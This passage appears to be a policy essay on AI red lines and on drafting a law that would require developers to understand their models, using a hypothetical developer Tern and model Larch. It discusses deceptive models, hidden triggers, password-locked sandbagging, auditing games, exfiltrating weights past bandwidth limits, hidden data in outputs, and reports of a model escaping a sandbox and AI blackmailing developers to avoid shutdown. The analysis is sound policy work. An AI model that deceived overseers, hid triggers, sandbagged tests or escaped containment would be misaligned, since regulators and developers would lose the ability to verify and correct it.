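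The World Economic Forum article is less strict. It calls formal proof the "gold standard" but is open to other approaches, and it mentions a safety case as one possible requirement for certification. It refers to "high-confidence guarantees" where Russell had asked for proofs, and it recommends automatic shutdown in case the safety case is wrong. It also says compliance should be difficult enough that a simple filter on a model's outputs would not achieve it. This makes sense if the aim is to improve safety engineering, but if a filter reliably prevented some harm, a harder rule would not make the public any safer.

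### When a ban on a behaviour becomes a demand for understanding

A ban on a behaviour covers every situation, including those that nobody tests. Suppose Tern runs Larch a million times in varied tests and never sees it break into a computer without permission. By the same 95% calculation used for the miss rates of Tern's detection tool, Larch could still break in about 3 times in every million runs. If customers run Larch a billion times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 break-ins a day. The calculation also assumes that Larch behaves the same way in use as in tests, and a deceptive model would not.

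Tern does not have to explain how Larch works if it can show that Larch is incapable of the prohibited behaviour or that something outside Larch prevents it. If Tern can show neither, and the law requires strong evidence that the behaviour will never occur, Tern has to show why Larch would not do it. For a trained network, that means evidence about internals. The ban then effectively requires Tern to understand Larch, although its text does not mention understanding.

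Suppose that self-copying is banned and that Larch runs only on Tern's servers. If Larch has 300 billion weights of two bytes each, a copy is 600 gigabytes. Tern could install hardware that limits each server to sending one gigabyte a day, which is enough for about 250,000 answers of 4,000 characters. Sending the weights out through one server would then take 600 days. It would take only one day if Larch could divide the job among 600 servers, so Tern would also have to limit the total sent from all servers and watch for hidden data in the answers. These are all facts about cables and conventional software, which engineers can test or formally verify. As with the heater controller, they would hold whatever Larch's objective was.

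The regulator would have to inspect the barrier carefully, because real ones can fail. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The barrier would also be useless if Tern published Larch's weights, since anyone could then run Larch on a machine without the barrier.

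A ban on breaking into computers is harder to satisfy if Tern sells Larch as an agent that looks for security flaws in customers' networks. Tern cannot argue that Larch is unable to break in, because the work requires that skill. Tern also cannot isolate Larch from other computers, because Larch has to send them commands. A permitted attack and a prohibited one may consist of the same commands and differ only in whether the network's owner agreed.

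Tern could let Larch contact only the addresses that a customer has registered. This would work for simple jobs, but a general programming agent often needs computers that nobody listed in advance. A second program could block commands that look like an attack, but it would have to judge from context whether the computer's owner had agreed, and Larch might disguise what it was doing. Tests can show that Larch respects the owner's wishes during testing, but not that it would do so when it inferred that nobody was watching. To show that, Tern would have to find the mechanism that makes Larch check for consent and establish that nothing switches it off.

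The interpretability methods of 2026 cannot establish that. If the law demanded near certainty, Tern could not sell this version of Larch. Russell accepts this outcome ("so be it"). Legislators who did not accept it could tolerate a low rate of violations, as aviation regulators tolerate a very low rate of catastrophic failures. Tern might then qualify with tests, filters and monitoring, though a deceptive Larch could qualify too. Whether a red line requires developers to understand their models therefore depends as much on the standard of evidence as on the behaviour it prohibits.

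### Whether red lines are clear enough to enforce

A common objection to red lines is that they sound firm but are hard to apply. Russell and his fellow contributors partly agree, and they suggest three criteria for a workable line. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable. A violation should be a severe harm that people plainly regard as unacceptable. The line should apply the same way across contexts, countries and times.

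They then list nine candidate red lines and admit that some fail. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction, like the earlier ban on helping anyone make a pathogen, is unclear because so much depends on the reader. Countries define defamation differently, and they disagree about which groups a law against discrimination should protect. Russell had earlier treated defamation as an obvious red line, including it in both of his 2023 statements to the Senate.

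Self-replication is clearer but still needs a definition. Tern's engineers might let Larch start extra copies of itself to divide up a long task. The article would prohibit only copying that a system does "autonomously", so a regulator would have to decide whether a general instruction from an engineer counts as permission. Unauthorised access to computers is probably the clearest candidate, since criminal law in many countries already prohibits it. Yet Tern found this line the hardest to comply with. A precise definition of a violation does not help a developer prove that there will never be one.

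The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* avoids the problem by not endorsing any particular line. Its organisers leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. That probably made it easier to recruit more than 300 prominent signatories, but it means they have not agreed on a rule. The organisers report that six areas of concern, including loss of control and offensive hacking, came up independently at every workshop they held. Agreeing that hacking is a concern is much easier than agreeing on which hacking tools a company may sell. Governments may not share the concerns either. Goldberg notes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that their views of the risks diverge sharply, especially between developed and developing countries.

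Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, suggested a more concrete test in September 2026. Stanciuc reports that he called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. A regulator could apply this test without understanding how the model works, because one documented escape would be enough. But the regulator would identify a dangerous system only after it had done something dangerous, whereas Russell wants the evidence before release.

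### What the campaigns ask for

Scientists in both China and the West support setting red lines that developers must show they will not cross. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between them, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories wanted domestic regulation and international cooperation to enforce the lines. They said developers should have to demonstrate compliance, and suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The line on deception is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the others.

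The *Global Call* followed in September 2025 and demanded that governments reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, called in a short statement for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. MIRI researchers turned the same demand into a draft treaty, described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

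| Proposal | Condition for going ahead | Role of model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Developers "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" | A reason for concern, but not part of the condition |
| IDAIS | Developers demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines | Not in the condition |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | None; governments agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" | Not in the call |
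| Superintelligence statement | Strong public support, and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | Not in the condition |
| Scher and colleagues | A halt "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges" | A reason for the halt, but not part of the condition |

None of these conditions mentions model internals, though their supporters often do. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the superintelligence statement, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that superintelligence would be a power "we could neither understand nor control". Jeffrey Ladish, whom Zvi also quotes, thinks it would be insane to develop superintelligence with "anything like our current level of understanding".

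The superintelligence statement could lead to a requirement that developers understand their systems, because scientists would need some reason to agree that the project was safe. Many would presumably want to know how the system works, though others might be satisfied with strong containment. The statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or who decides whether they have. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the institute has an interest in that result.

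MIRI's draft relies most heavily on the claim that nobody understands current models. Scher and colleagues describe trained networks as "effectively opaque to human observers" and argue that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. However, they propose to limit computation. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, the level at which Miotti and Wasil would have left training to an international consortium, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the limit. Even if Tern could explain every mechanism in Larch, it might not be allowed to train Larch's successor until the parties changed the limit. The treaty would also restrict research into better training algorithms, since these let developers build more capable models with the same computation.

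The rule is this blunt because nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. A behavioural red line would be little help, because a system might first cross it when it was already too capable to stop. Scher admits that his plan has weak points, such as verifying a ban on research and finding small data centres.

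Two other campaigns want to stop development before that point. Control AI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes a 20-year prohibition on superintelligence, so its main condition is the passage of time. PauseAI, which signed the *Global Call*, campaigns for a pause on training the most powerful models until people know how to build them safely.

### What governments did in 2026

The *Global Call* proposed that states endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Its organisers held a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but in their account of the year they describe meetings and growing interest, and no set of red lines that states had adopted. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons, and this list could become the basis for a prohibited use.

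In September, Türk asked for international red lines on AI and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Two weeks later, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. Amodei then asked the Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons and for common standards for testing models. The American representative opposed a global regulatory body at the same meeting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

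Several groups of states have since signed general appeals. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier models, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. President Macron of France said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He wants companies to accept its principles before they can sell in a market, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. Making market access conditional on the principles would give them some force, but no law yet backs Macron's proposal.

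At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The closing declaration is a political appeal, not an agreement, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The next day Guterres asked the Security Council for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Either behavioural tests or an examination of model internals could satisfy that request.

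### Whether anyone can show that superintelligence is safe before building it

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the superintelligence statement sets a condition that nobody could meet without breaking the ban. In a debate with Tegmark in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he argued that researchers can find out whether superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it and studying them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, which would give that group a monopoly. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes Ball calling a consortium of governments, which already control armies and police, "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

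Ball also doubts that legislators could define superintelligence without banning useful systems. A broad definition would prohibit the kind of AI he expects by about 2030, one that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics and speeds up many sciences without posing the dangers that Tegmark fears.

Tegmark replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. It would list harms that society will not accept, and a company would have to convince independent experts that its system is sufficiently unlikely to cause them. He used the drug thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, to explain why the list should be broad. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not stop one that damages the kidneys, so regulators ask companies to measure every side effect. This answers the problem of definition well, but it is also an argument against short lists of red lines, which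 cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Tegmark's proposal also turns the ban into a licensing system, as Ball pointed out and Tegmark more or less accepted.

Ball then objected that regulators do not usually ask companies to prove a negative. The US aviation regulator requires positive statements about an aircraft's parts, for example that the metal in a turbine blade meets a certain standard, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. Tegmark agreed, and said that a company could likewise submit a number, such as the average flying time between failures. He also cited the limit on reactor meltdowns. His reply removes the demand for absolute proof but does not resolve Ball's deeper difficulty. Engineers can make positive statements about turbine blades because they know what each part does and how it can fail, whereas Tern has no comparable list of parts for Larch.

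The reactor example is also the best reply to Ball's claim that researchers must build first, because designers calculate the risk of a meltdown before they get permission to build. A regulator could judge a superintelligence the same way only if researchers had a theory that predicted a system's behaviour from its design and training, and no such theory exists for neural networks. Ball is therefore probably right about systems trained with current methods. But his argument does not show that training them is acceptable, and someone who shares Tegmark's view of the danger could take it as a reason to wait for the theory.

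The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the experiment would be. Ball assumes that researchers can study a powerful system in a constrained setting. Scher thinks that a superintelligence anywhere on Earth would threaten people everywhere, so the test itself could cause the catastrophe. The escape at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that existing containment can fail against systems well short of superintelligence. Researchers could reduce the danger by studying weaker systems first, but they would then need reason to believe that the findings apply to stronger ones. This is one of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify. Ball accepts that extreme risks can justify rules beyond ordinary liability, since a company cannot compensate anyone for human extinction. But he has seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction, so he gives more weight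 to the danger of a government monopoly.

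## How an understanding requirement could be drafted

The licensing bills, proof schemes and red lines do not specify what a developer would have to do to show that it understands a model. Even Hubinger, who wants such a rule, finds it "very unclear what it would look like" to prove this, and in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* he calls finding an answer an extremely critical open problem.

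A drafter first has to decide which models to cover. Most bills set a threshold based on training computation, because a developer knows that figure before training starts. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and a little extra training can make a model much more dangerous. A threshold based on capability, such as completing a certain number of simulated attacks after fine-tuning, tracks danger more closely. However, a developer would learn whether the rule applied to its model only after paying to train it.

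The drafter also has to say what the developer must understand. Nobody can comply with a rule that covers the whole model. A rule about one dangerous capability is more manageable. For example, Tern might have to explain how Larch finds flaws in software, but it could then ignore any danger the rule does not name. A rule about the model's goals would most directly address Hubinger's concern about deceptive models, but researchers have no established way to identify a network's goals from its weights. One compromise is to list a few dangerous behaviours and require the developer to explain why the model refrains from them, which would address the model's intentions without requiring a full account of them.

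The test, the pass mark, the timing and the penalty for failure depend on one another. If failing only means filing a report, a loose test may be enough. If failing keeps a product worth billions off the market, Tern will put great effort into passing, and some ways of passing don't require understanding the model.

### What Hubinger wants from a test

Hubinger does not want the law to prescribe a method, even mechanistic interpretability, partly because the best techniques may change and partly because people will accept a neutral standard more readily. He also wants developers to show enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and to show more as models become more capable. He admits that perhaps nobody has yet understood any model well enough to meet such a standard, so a regulator may have no passing example to help decide how much understanding to require.

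In later comments he added that the test should concern the worst case rather than the average, and should not depend on one narrow set of inputs. Otherwise a developer could understand Larch's ordinary behaviour well and still know nothing about the rare situation in which it does harm. This is the hardest criterion to meet, because a regulator can run only a limited number of trials, which may not include the worst case.

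### Predicting the model's next word

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (June 2023), the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a test that a regulator could score with simple arithmetic. The government would give the developer a few hundred varied prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". Without running the model, the developer would predict its most likely next tokens for each prompt and their probabilities. The developer could use other AI systems to help only if it could predict their outputs equally well. The prompts would change with each attempt, and the developer would pass if its average error stayed within a fixed tolerance.

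Turner does not give a formula for the error. One possible choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the actual probabilities *p* with the predicted probabilities *q*:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose that Larch would continue a prompt with one of three tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that Tern predicted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

*D* = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.04

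The score is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A perfect prediction scores 0, and someone who knew nothing and gave each token a probability of one third would score about 0.20, so Tern did fairly well.

An average can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and Tern scores 0.04 on 299 of 300 prompts. The last prompt is a request for help with a network attack. Tern predicts a 95% chance that Larch will start to refuse and a 5% chance that it will start to comply, but the true chance that it complies is 99%. That error scores about 2.9, but the average is still just under 0.05, so Tern passes. Turner suggests giving more weight to important prompts, such as those that try to turn the model into an autonomous agent. This helps if the regulator already knows which prompts are important.

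He saw several advantages in the test. He thought developers would probably have to understand a model in order to predict it so finely, and they would have a financial reason to build more predictable models. The test also doesn't depend on any particular theory of how AI might become dangerous. And governments could use it to decide when to lift a ban on training, whereas the end date of a 30-year limit on computation would be more or less arbitrary. He imagined developers repeating the test at regular checkpoints during training.

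The rule would also be extremely strict. Turner doubted that anyone could pass without serious effort even for a two-layer language model with 6.3 million weights, and Larch has tens of thousands of times as many. He replied "Good" to the objection that nobody could train new frontier models for a long time, but he conceded that the wait might be too long and said he was not lobbying for the rule as it stood. As a compromise, he suggested starting with a generous tolerance and tightening it over time.

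Hubinger's main objection is that developers can predict a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts without understanding it. He says the best way to learn to predict language models would be to study web text and practise guessing the next word. In the discussion under Turner's post, he gave the counterexample of a deceptive superintelligence that predicts web text almost perfectly because doing so serves a hidden aim. Its developers could forecast its outputs by assuming that it predicts perfectly and working out for themselves what would come next in web text, without using any details of the system. Their scores would improve as they got better at predicting text, but their forecasts would fail once the model had a good opportunity to act on its real aim.

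On 26 June 2023, Turner edited his post to say that passing his test would not be enough to show that a model was safe. He added that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely and use prediction as one test among several. He still thought that exact probabilities would reveal something about a model's internals. He also pointed out that developers would have to predict a series of weaker models before they got to a superintelligence.

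A dishonest developer would have easier ways to pass the test. One commenter suggested that a developer could train a model to be very stupid unless a secret string of characters comes before the prompt. The government would not have the string, so it would see only the stupid model, which is easy to predict. The commenter compared this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test. Turner said this concerned him. Another proposal was to train the model towards simple statistics about which word tends to follow which, so that the developer could predict it from a table. This worried Turner less, because he thought it would badly damage the model's performance. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could pass by correctly predicting that its model will cause harm. Turner agreed, since he had meant the test to measure predictability,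 not safety.

The same discussion produced a better version of the test, in which the regulator also edits the model's activations. The regulator might switch off some components, or insert activations from a different prompt, and have the developer predict the result. Knowledge of web text would help little, because no text on the web records what Larch outputs when part of it is missing. Tern would need some account of what the missing part does. This version is still open to the secret-string cheat, though edits could sometimes expose a mechanism that ordinary prompts leave inactive.

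A regulator could also set an easier test by asking developers only to predict a system's outcomes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that anticipating every step a system takes is impractical and perhaps undesirable, since people often want outputs they could not have produced themselves. It recommends predicting whether the outcome will be good, for example whether a self-driving car will arrive safely on a foggy, winding road. A separate statistical model can make that prediction from past results. The prediction would be valuable to a passenger, but that model need not represent anything inside the system, so a law that accepted it would no longer require understanding.

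On 26 March 2024 Turner wrote that he no longer endorsed his proposal because "I don't believe in deceptive alignment", meaning the idea that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue a different aim later. He also no longer thought that training a large enough language model on text was inherently dangerous. He did not say the test had failed. Even so, the proposal now has few natural supporters, because people who still expect deceptive models have Hubinger's reason not to rely on the test, and people who do not expect them have much less reason to impose something so strict.

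### Checking an explanation by swapping activations

A regulator could instead make the developer submit an explanation and then check it against the model. Redwood Research's 2022 method, *Causal Scrubbing*, does this by replacing activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. To test the claim that one component of a network only detects whether a number is even, researchers can replace its activation with one recorded on a different even number. If the claim is right, the output should not change. They make many such replacements at random, both in the parts of the network covered by the explanation and in the parts it labels irrelevant, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains.

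Hubinger objects that the method shows an explanation to be sufficient but not necessary. Tern could claim that every component of Larch matters for every behaviour and that no two inputs are interchangeable. The method would then permit no replacements, so Larch would behave exactly as before and this empty explanation would get a perfect score. Hubinger also thinks the method is too restrictive about the form an explanation must take. The replacements come from a chosen collection of inputs, so the score is again an average over those inputs. Using all the training data would help, but he doubts it would fully solve the problem.

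Redwood researchers replied that they were experimenting with a penalty for explanations that involve more of the network. They also wanted to let an adversary try to restore parts that were unimportant according to the explanation, which should make no difference if the explanation is right. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns a similar idea into statistical tests and applies them to six circuits from earlier research. One tests whether a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. If the rule required minimality, Tern could not simply name the whole network.

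The empty explanation is therefore fixable, but honest explanations have trouble passing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained small models with most weights set to zero to make their circuits unusually easy to read. Even these circuits were "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", and the paper relied on a milder check, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with their average values. If a model built to be understood cannot pass, Larch would not pass either, and a regulator that switched to the milder check would have to know how much weaker it was.

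### Finding planted flaws

The 100-model test that Wasil and colleagues suggested is an auditing game, in which one team secretly gives a model some flaw and another team tries to find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such a game on a large scale in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods. This produced 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

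The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second AI to write many passages of raw text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without examining internals. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. In one case, the investigator discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it, but in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that did not use internals.

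So a company could win an auditing game mostly by skilful questioning. A drafter who wants evidence about internals could forbid such questioning, but that would ban the methods that work best. Hubinger's more basic objection is that these games assess tools. Tern could win every game with an excellent tool and never learn anything about Larch. Hubinger would still let a developer use a good result to show that its tool is reliable.

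An auditing game also has to include harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two human teams, run by the UK AI Security Institute with outside partners. One team trained some models to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave others harmless but strange habits, such as using too many double negatives. The other team, the auditors, could not reliably tell the two kinds apart, with or without access to internals. Probes detected deception in one of the underperforming models, but the strange habits also set them off.

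Whoever plants the flaws also strongly influences the score. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that every version of a quirk appeared about equally often. Interpretability tools still worked much better on some versions than on others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, and much harder to find when a model had learned them from another model's outputs. If Tern chose the method, it could choose an easy one, and a regulator would have little basis for judging which method was realistic.

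In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that models already had, rather than planting it, and then edited the prompt to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 wrongly described the range of a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min" but did not act as the limits of the range. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

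The team then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials the predictor could also use one of three tools that read activations. All three had done well in earlier games with planted flaws, but none improved its predictions here. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

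Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to find because narrow training often leaves a concept active inside the model that has nothing to do with the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever does not belong. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt, where it does not stand out. Their experiment covered only behaviours that a change of prompt can explain, and the predictor was not allowed to intervene on the model's activations, which might have helped. Even so, a regulator who approved Larch because Tern's tools had found planted flaws would be assuming that this success carries over to natural mistakes, and in this experiment it did not.

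### Explaining failures that have already happened

Hubinger also considered a rule that applies only after something goes wrong. He suggested that if AI develops slowly enough for people to survive the early failures, it might be enough for companies to explain exactly why each one occurred. This would be a demanding standard, perhaps demanding enough to prevent later catastrophes. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why its model broke out of a testing environment in July 2026, and might have had to keep the model offline until it could.

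This has the advantage of using real failures. The obvious way to cheat is to tell a plausible story afterwards, so the law would have to require an explanation that a test could prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers who use interpretability for debugging should meet a similar standard, and finds that work on causal mechanisms meets it more often than work that only builds intuitions. Karvonen and colleagues show how a regulator might test an explanation. If the parameter names caused Gemma's mistake, renaming them should remove it, and it did. Such an investigation costs them about one or two dollars.

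However, the explanation about parameter names does not describe what happens inside Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues also examined four published cases in which a tool had identified the cause of a model's odd behaviour from its activations. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because of faulty training data. They report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A company could therefore explain many failures correctly without looking at internals. Hubinger may accept this, since he does not want to prescribe a method. But it is not acceptable when changing the prompt cannot settle the question, as when a company needs to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so.

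A rule requiring developers to explain past failures also covers only failures that someone noticed and reported. If a deceptive model is waiting for a rare opportunity, its developer has no failures to explain, and the first one might be irreversible.

### Removing a behaviour by removing data

Hubinger's last suggestion is that developers should correct bad behaviour only by removing training data. They usually add examples of good behaviour instead, which can work even if they have no idea what caused the problem. To remove the right data, Tern would need to know which of the texts it trained on had taught Larch the bad behaviour.

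Running the test literally would mean retraining the model without those texts, which is far too expensive for frontier models. Hubinger acknowledged this and said he had no good approximation but expected researchers could find one. Barez and colleagues survey methods that estimate how much each training example influenced a model, including some designed to avoid retraining. Orgad and colleagues cite work on robots in which such estimates helped researchers discard two-thirds of the training data and still get leading results. Robots that learn from a limited set of demonstrations are a much easier case than a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

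Tern could also pass this test crudely. If Larch gave dangerous advice about network attacks, Tern could delete every document that mentions computer security. The advice would probably become less effective, but Tern would have learned only that models learn about security from texts about security. The rule would need to limit how much data Tern could remove and require Larch to keep its other abilities. Some behaviours may not come from any identifiable group of texts. For example, Larch might have learned to give answers its examiners liked because training rewarded it for doing so.

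### An illustrative clause

Each of these tests has some value, but a determined company could pass any of them without the understanding that Hubinger wants. A drafter could combine their better features. The clause below is an invented example.

> (1) A developer must not use a covered model, or let others use it, until the regulator accepts an understanding report on that model. Running a model only to test it does not count as use. (2) A covered model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, reaches a capability level on the regulator's list, or is derived from a covered model. (3) The report must explain what leads the model to refrain from each behaviour on the regulator's list of dangerous behaviours. The developer may use any method that yields predictions. (4) The regulator must test those predictions under undisclosed conditions, including changes to the model's activations.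 A report fails if any prediction misses by more than the limit for the model's capability level. (5) After a failure, the developer may use the model only where the model could not carry out the listed behaviours even if it tried. The regulator must test each resubmitted report under new conditions.

The third paragraph leaves the method open, and the fourth makes the limit stricter for more capable models. One bad miss is enough to fail, so Tern's 299 good predictions could not make up for its error about the network attack. The fifth paragraph gives a company that cannot explain its model a way to keep using it, much as the program around the heater controller made it unnecessary to explain the network.

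**A fine-tuned copy.** Suppose a hospital pays Tern to fine-tune Larch on medical records. The copy is a derived model, so it needs its own report. Turner counted this as a strength of his test, because a developer that understands a small change should still be able to predict the result. Tern could reuse most of the old report and test what changed. But if thousands of customers want their own versions, the regulator will soon have more reports than it can read, and legislators will be pressed to exempt minor changes. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted all their hidden behaviours with small sets of added weights. A safer exemption would cover a class of changes that Tern had shown in advance to leave the relevant mechanism intact, if it could show that.

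If Tern publishes Larch's weights, the clause works only on the day of release. After that, Tern can no longer confine Larch as the fifth paragraph requires. Anyone who trains away Larch's refusals would owe the regulator a new report, but the regulator could not find them, and an explanation of why the original model refuses would have little value. For open releases, the drafter would have to require an explanation that still holds after fine-tuning, and probably nobody could supply one for a model with dangerous capabilities. Publication would help the regulator in one way, because outside researchers could check Tern's report much more thoroughly than with a closed model. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations.

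**A model used only inside the company.** The clause covers this case because it applies to use as well as release. Tern needs an accepted report before its engineers can use Larch to write code for Larch's successor. If they use a version that complies with every request, Tern cannot explain what leads it to refrain, because it never refrains. Tern could then run that version only in a sealed environment. Companies would dislike this, but it seems right for a model with no safeguards of its own. The exception for testing is the weak point, because Tern could say that it is testing Larch on real engineering work and keep testing for a year. The drafter would need to limit how long tests may last and what systems the model may reach, and to require Tern to tell the regulator that Larch exists.

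**A model with a hidden trigger.** Suppose first that Tern has made Larch perform badly unless it is given a secret password, to keep it off the regulator's capability list. The regulator could counter this by fine-tuning Larch before measuring what it can do. Taylor and colleagues found that training their underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in all of them. They warn that models with passwords may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

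Suppose instead that the trigger affects what Larch tries to do, and that Tern does not know about it. Larch refuses to attack networks until somebody shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048. Tern attributes the refusals to a real mechanism, and every prediction comes true, including those about edited activations, unless the regulator happens to disturb the part of the network that recognises the factors. Fine-tuning does not expose the trigger either, so the regulator accepts the report. The clause therefore fails in the case that led Hubinger to ask for such a rule, although it would catch more than a purely behavioural test. It could fully cover this case only if Tern had to show that nothing else in Larch can override the mechanism, which no method available in 2026 can do.

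### A fixed test or a general duty

Legislators could write a specific test into the statute, as Turner's proposal would. Tern would know in advance what it had to do, the regulator would have little discretion to abuse, and a court could check the score. But companies would train their models to pass that test, and legislators would have to amend the statute whenever somebody found a new way to cheat.

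The science is also moving too fast for a statute to specify a test. Sheshadri and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and by August other researchers had given reasons to doubt that success with planted flaws carries over to natural ones. A statute passed in the spring could have relied on a test that looked much weaker by autumn. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability lacks agreed benchmarks like those other machine learning researchers use to judge new methods. A legislature that picked a benchmark now would be deciding a question that researchers have not settled, and would probably tie the law to a single method, which Hubinger wanted to avoid.

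The alternative is a general duty to understand a model well enough to rule out certain harms, with a regulator setting the tests. Bank regulators did something similar when they asked for "conceptual soundness" and left the details to guidance and supervision. The regulator could revise the tests as research advances, for instance by adopting parts of the framework that Barez and colleagues propose for judging claims about mechanisms, and dropping them if something better appeared. But the duty may come to mean very little. Banks and their supervisors already knew what a well-designed statistical model looked like, whereas nobody has an example of a frontier model that its developer understands well enough. Companies could therefore argue that whatever they already do is the best available, and a hostile regulator could reject every report.

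A statute can limit this danger by fixing the parts of a test that are least likely to go out of date. The legislature can require undisclosed test conditions, scoring by the worst error, harmless decoys in any auditing game and coverage of internal use without knowing which interpretability tool is best. It can leave the tools, the numerical limits and the list of behaviours to the regulator. The illustrative clause divides the work in roughly this way, though it omits decoys.

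The pass mark is harder to delegate, because it determines whether the rule is a ban. In the near future, no frontier model will meet limits strict enough to catch a deceptive model, but setting limits that Larch can meet would mean approving models whose developers understand only a small part of them. Turner's idea of starting with a generous tolerance and tightening it would give companies time to improve, but in the meantime an accepted report would be weak evidence of safety, and the regulator would have to say so plainly.

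## Who would judge compliance

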